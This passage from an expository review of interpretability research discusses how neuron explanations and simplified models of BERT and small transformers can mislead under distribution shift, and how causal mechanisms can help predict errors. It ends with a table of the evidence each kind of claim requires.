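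In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) gave an early warning that the sentences with the highest values for a neuron can suggest different meanings in different datasets. They studied BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. For each sentence, they took one vector of 768 numbers from the model's final layer and treated each number as a neuron. They then looked at the ten sentences with the highest value for a given neuron. For neuron 221, the top sentences from a collection of online questions were about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia began with dates and described historical events, and many of those from novels described someone taking an object out of a bag or pocket.

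Bolukbasi and colleagues repeated this with randomly chosen neurons and about 625,000 sentences from four datasets. Two annotators looked for a common pattern in each group of ten sentences.

| How the ten sentences were chosen | Groups in which both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|
| Highest values for a neuron | 20 of 25 |
| Highest values along a random direction | 27 of 33 |
| At random | 4 of 29 |

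Each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets. Random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, so a clear pattern is not evidence that a particular neuron has a special role. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this partly by the way BERT places similar sentences close together, which makes the highest values in any direction likely to come from neighbouring sentences. Each dataset also occupies its own part of the space, so the top sentences for each dataset come from a different neighbourhood.

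Some directions kept part of their meaning across datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that a word's frequency steadily rose or fell as a neuron's value increased for 27.0% of neuron–word pairs in the novels and 22.7% in one of the Wikipedia datasets. For about 5.9% of pairs, the frequency rose in both datasets or fell in both, compared with roughly 3.1% if the two datasets had been unrelated. A researcher who used only one dataset could not have distinguished these pairs from the rest.

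The same problem affects simplified versions of a model. Friedman and colleagues simplified the second attention layer of their bracket transformers by keeping only the most important directions in its keys and queries, the vectors that determine where a token attends. They calculated these directions from 1,000 training strings. With only four directions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, the original remained almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. Relying on the simplified model would therefore have meant underestimating how well the transformer generalises.

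A simplification that uses no data can fail too. Friedman and colleagues replaced the layer's attention pattern with one that attends only to the highest-scoring token. The simplified model matched the original closely except on strings with deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate. A researcher relying on it would therefore have overestimated the transformer's ability.

Friedman and colleagues also trained larger models to predict the next character in Java code, then tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go. Models with a single attention head simplified again matched the originals less well in the new languages. The largest gap came from a head that appears to copy earlier words. When the original model correctly predicted characters in a repeated word, the simplified version made the same prediction 75% of the time in Java but as little as 61% of the time in the new languages.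 More deeply nested Java code showed no clear gap, so a shift in the data does not always undermine an explanation. All these models were small by current standards, and the researchers simplified only one component at a time.

A broader sample could prevent some of these failures, but not all. Friedman and colleagues point out that a feature can matter for generalisation but account for little of the variation in the activations, so a method that keeps only the directions with the most variation may discard it. They also give an example from neuroscience that supports using natural data. Some cells in the retina respond only when an object moves differently from its background, which researchers could not have discovered with the simple bars and grids of early experiments.

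### Mechanisms that predict errors after a shift

More recent work suggests that knowing a model's mechanism can still be useful when the inputs change. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried to predict which of a model's answers would be correct. They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks, including the sentences with two names, price comparisons, factual questions and multiple-choice exams. For each task they changed the inputs in two ways, such as adding typos or rephrasing the prompt. The changes left the task the same but lowered the model's accuracy, for example from 98% to 71% on rephrased sentences about names.

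Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, works as follows:

1. Use DAS on ordinary prompts to find where the model stores an important variable, such as the position of the repeated name.
2. Run the model on a new prompt and record the activation at that location.
3. Patch this activation into several ordinary prompts that the model answers correctly.
4. Check how often the model then gives the answer that the variable's value implies. If it does so consistently, predict that its answer to the new prompt is correct.

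Huang and colleagues scored each method by its AUROC on equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers. Counterfactual simulation was the best method on eight of the ten shifts, and its average AUROC was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods. The AUROC of the model's own confidence fell from 0.935 on ordinary sentences about names to 0.650 on rephrased ones. A classifier trained on the last token's activation fell from 0.822 to 0.444, which is worse than guessing. It had learned a feature that accompanied correct answers on the ordinary prompts but did not help to produce them.

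The results also depend on how researchers extract the model's answer. When Huang and colleagues changed the currency format in the price task, counterfactual simulation scored 0.856 if they took the answer from the model's text. If they used only the probabilities of the first few tokens, it scored 0.624, about the same as the model's own confidence.

This is evidence that a mechanism identified on one distribution can be informative about another. But the method cannot predict behaviour after a shift from the original data alone, because it requires running the model on every new prompt and inspecting its activations. The shifts were also mild, since accuracy never fell below 55% and the correct procedure for each task stayed the same. The method also depends on a good hypothesis about the task. Huang and colleagues had only a rough one for the multiple-choice exams, where the method did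 no better than the model's confidence on ordinary questions.

The experiment also provides an independent check on DAS. Directions with higher interchange intervention accuracy generally predicted correctness better, but some directions in early layers had high accuracy and still predicted correctness poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these early variables whether or not it answers correctly. They recommend preferring the direction that better predicts the model's errors when two directions control the output equally well.

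### The inputs that each kind of claim must cover

Whether natural data are enough depends on what a researcher wants to claim.

| Claim | What the evidence must cover |
|---|---|
| Average behaviour | A fresh sample from the stated distribution |
| Natural mechanism | The same distribution, plus interventions that separate correlated features |
| Sufficiency for control | The altered activations, at the strengths and in the contexts where people will use them |
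| Behaviour after a shift | A sample from the new distribution |
| Guarantee for all inputs | Every input that a user or attacker could supply |

Inputs outside the natural data are irrelevant to a model's average behaviour on that data. If a model makes no errors on 10,000 prompts drawn independently from a distribution, its error rate on that distribution is below about 0.03% with 95% confidence. The functions f, g and h are interchangeable when only average behaviour matters.

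Natural data alone can't support a claim about the natural mechanism, because no natural data point can distinguish a network that computes f from one that computes h. The researcher has to change x₁ and x₂ separately, then check whether the effect comes from parts of the network that matter on natural inputs. Two networks that compute the same function can also have different natural mechanisms. For example, one network might compute g using a hidden unit that computes x₁ − x₂. That unit is zero on all the natural data, so an account of the natural mechanism can leave it out. Another network might compute g using one unit for 101·x₁ and another for −100·x₂. Both units are active on nearly every natural input, and removing either would change the output greatly.

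The claim that an intervention is sufficient to control a model is about the intervention itself, so the altered activations do not have to be natural. An engineer who wants to steer a model may not care whether the steering works through a dormant pathway of the kind that Makelov and colleagues describe, but still needs to check for side effects in varied contexts. Liu and Chen's planted pathways showed that successful control is not evidence of the natural mechanism.

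The original data can support a prediction about behaviour after a shift only with an added assumption about what will stay the same. If x₂ falls slightly below x₁, as in the input (1, 0.9), the functions f, h and g give 1, 0.95 and 11. A small sample from the new distribution would be more informative here than any amount of the original data. If no sample is available, a researcher can test the explanation on several other distributions, as Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend, although the real shift may be of a different kind.

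A guarantee for all inputs requires a proof, because sampling can refute the guarantee with a single natural counterexample but cannot establish it. For a language model, the proof has to cover every string of tokens that the system accepts. Researchers can make this easier by proving the claim for a larger set with a simpler shape, such as an ellipsoid that contains every possible input to an MLP layer. If the claim holds throughout the ellipsoid, it holds for every string. If it fails somewhere, the failure may be at a vector that no string produces, so researchers still have to find a string that causes it or prove the claim for a smaller set.
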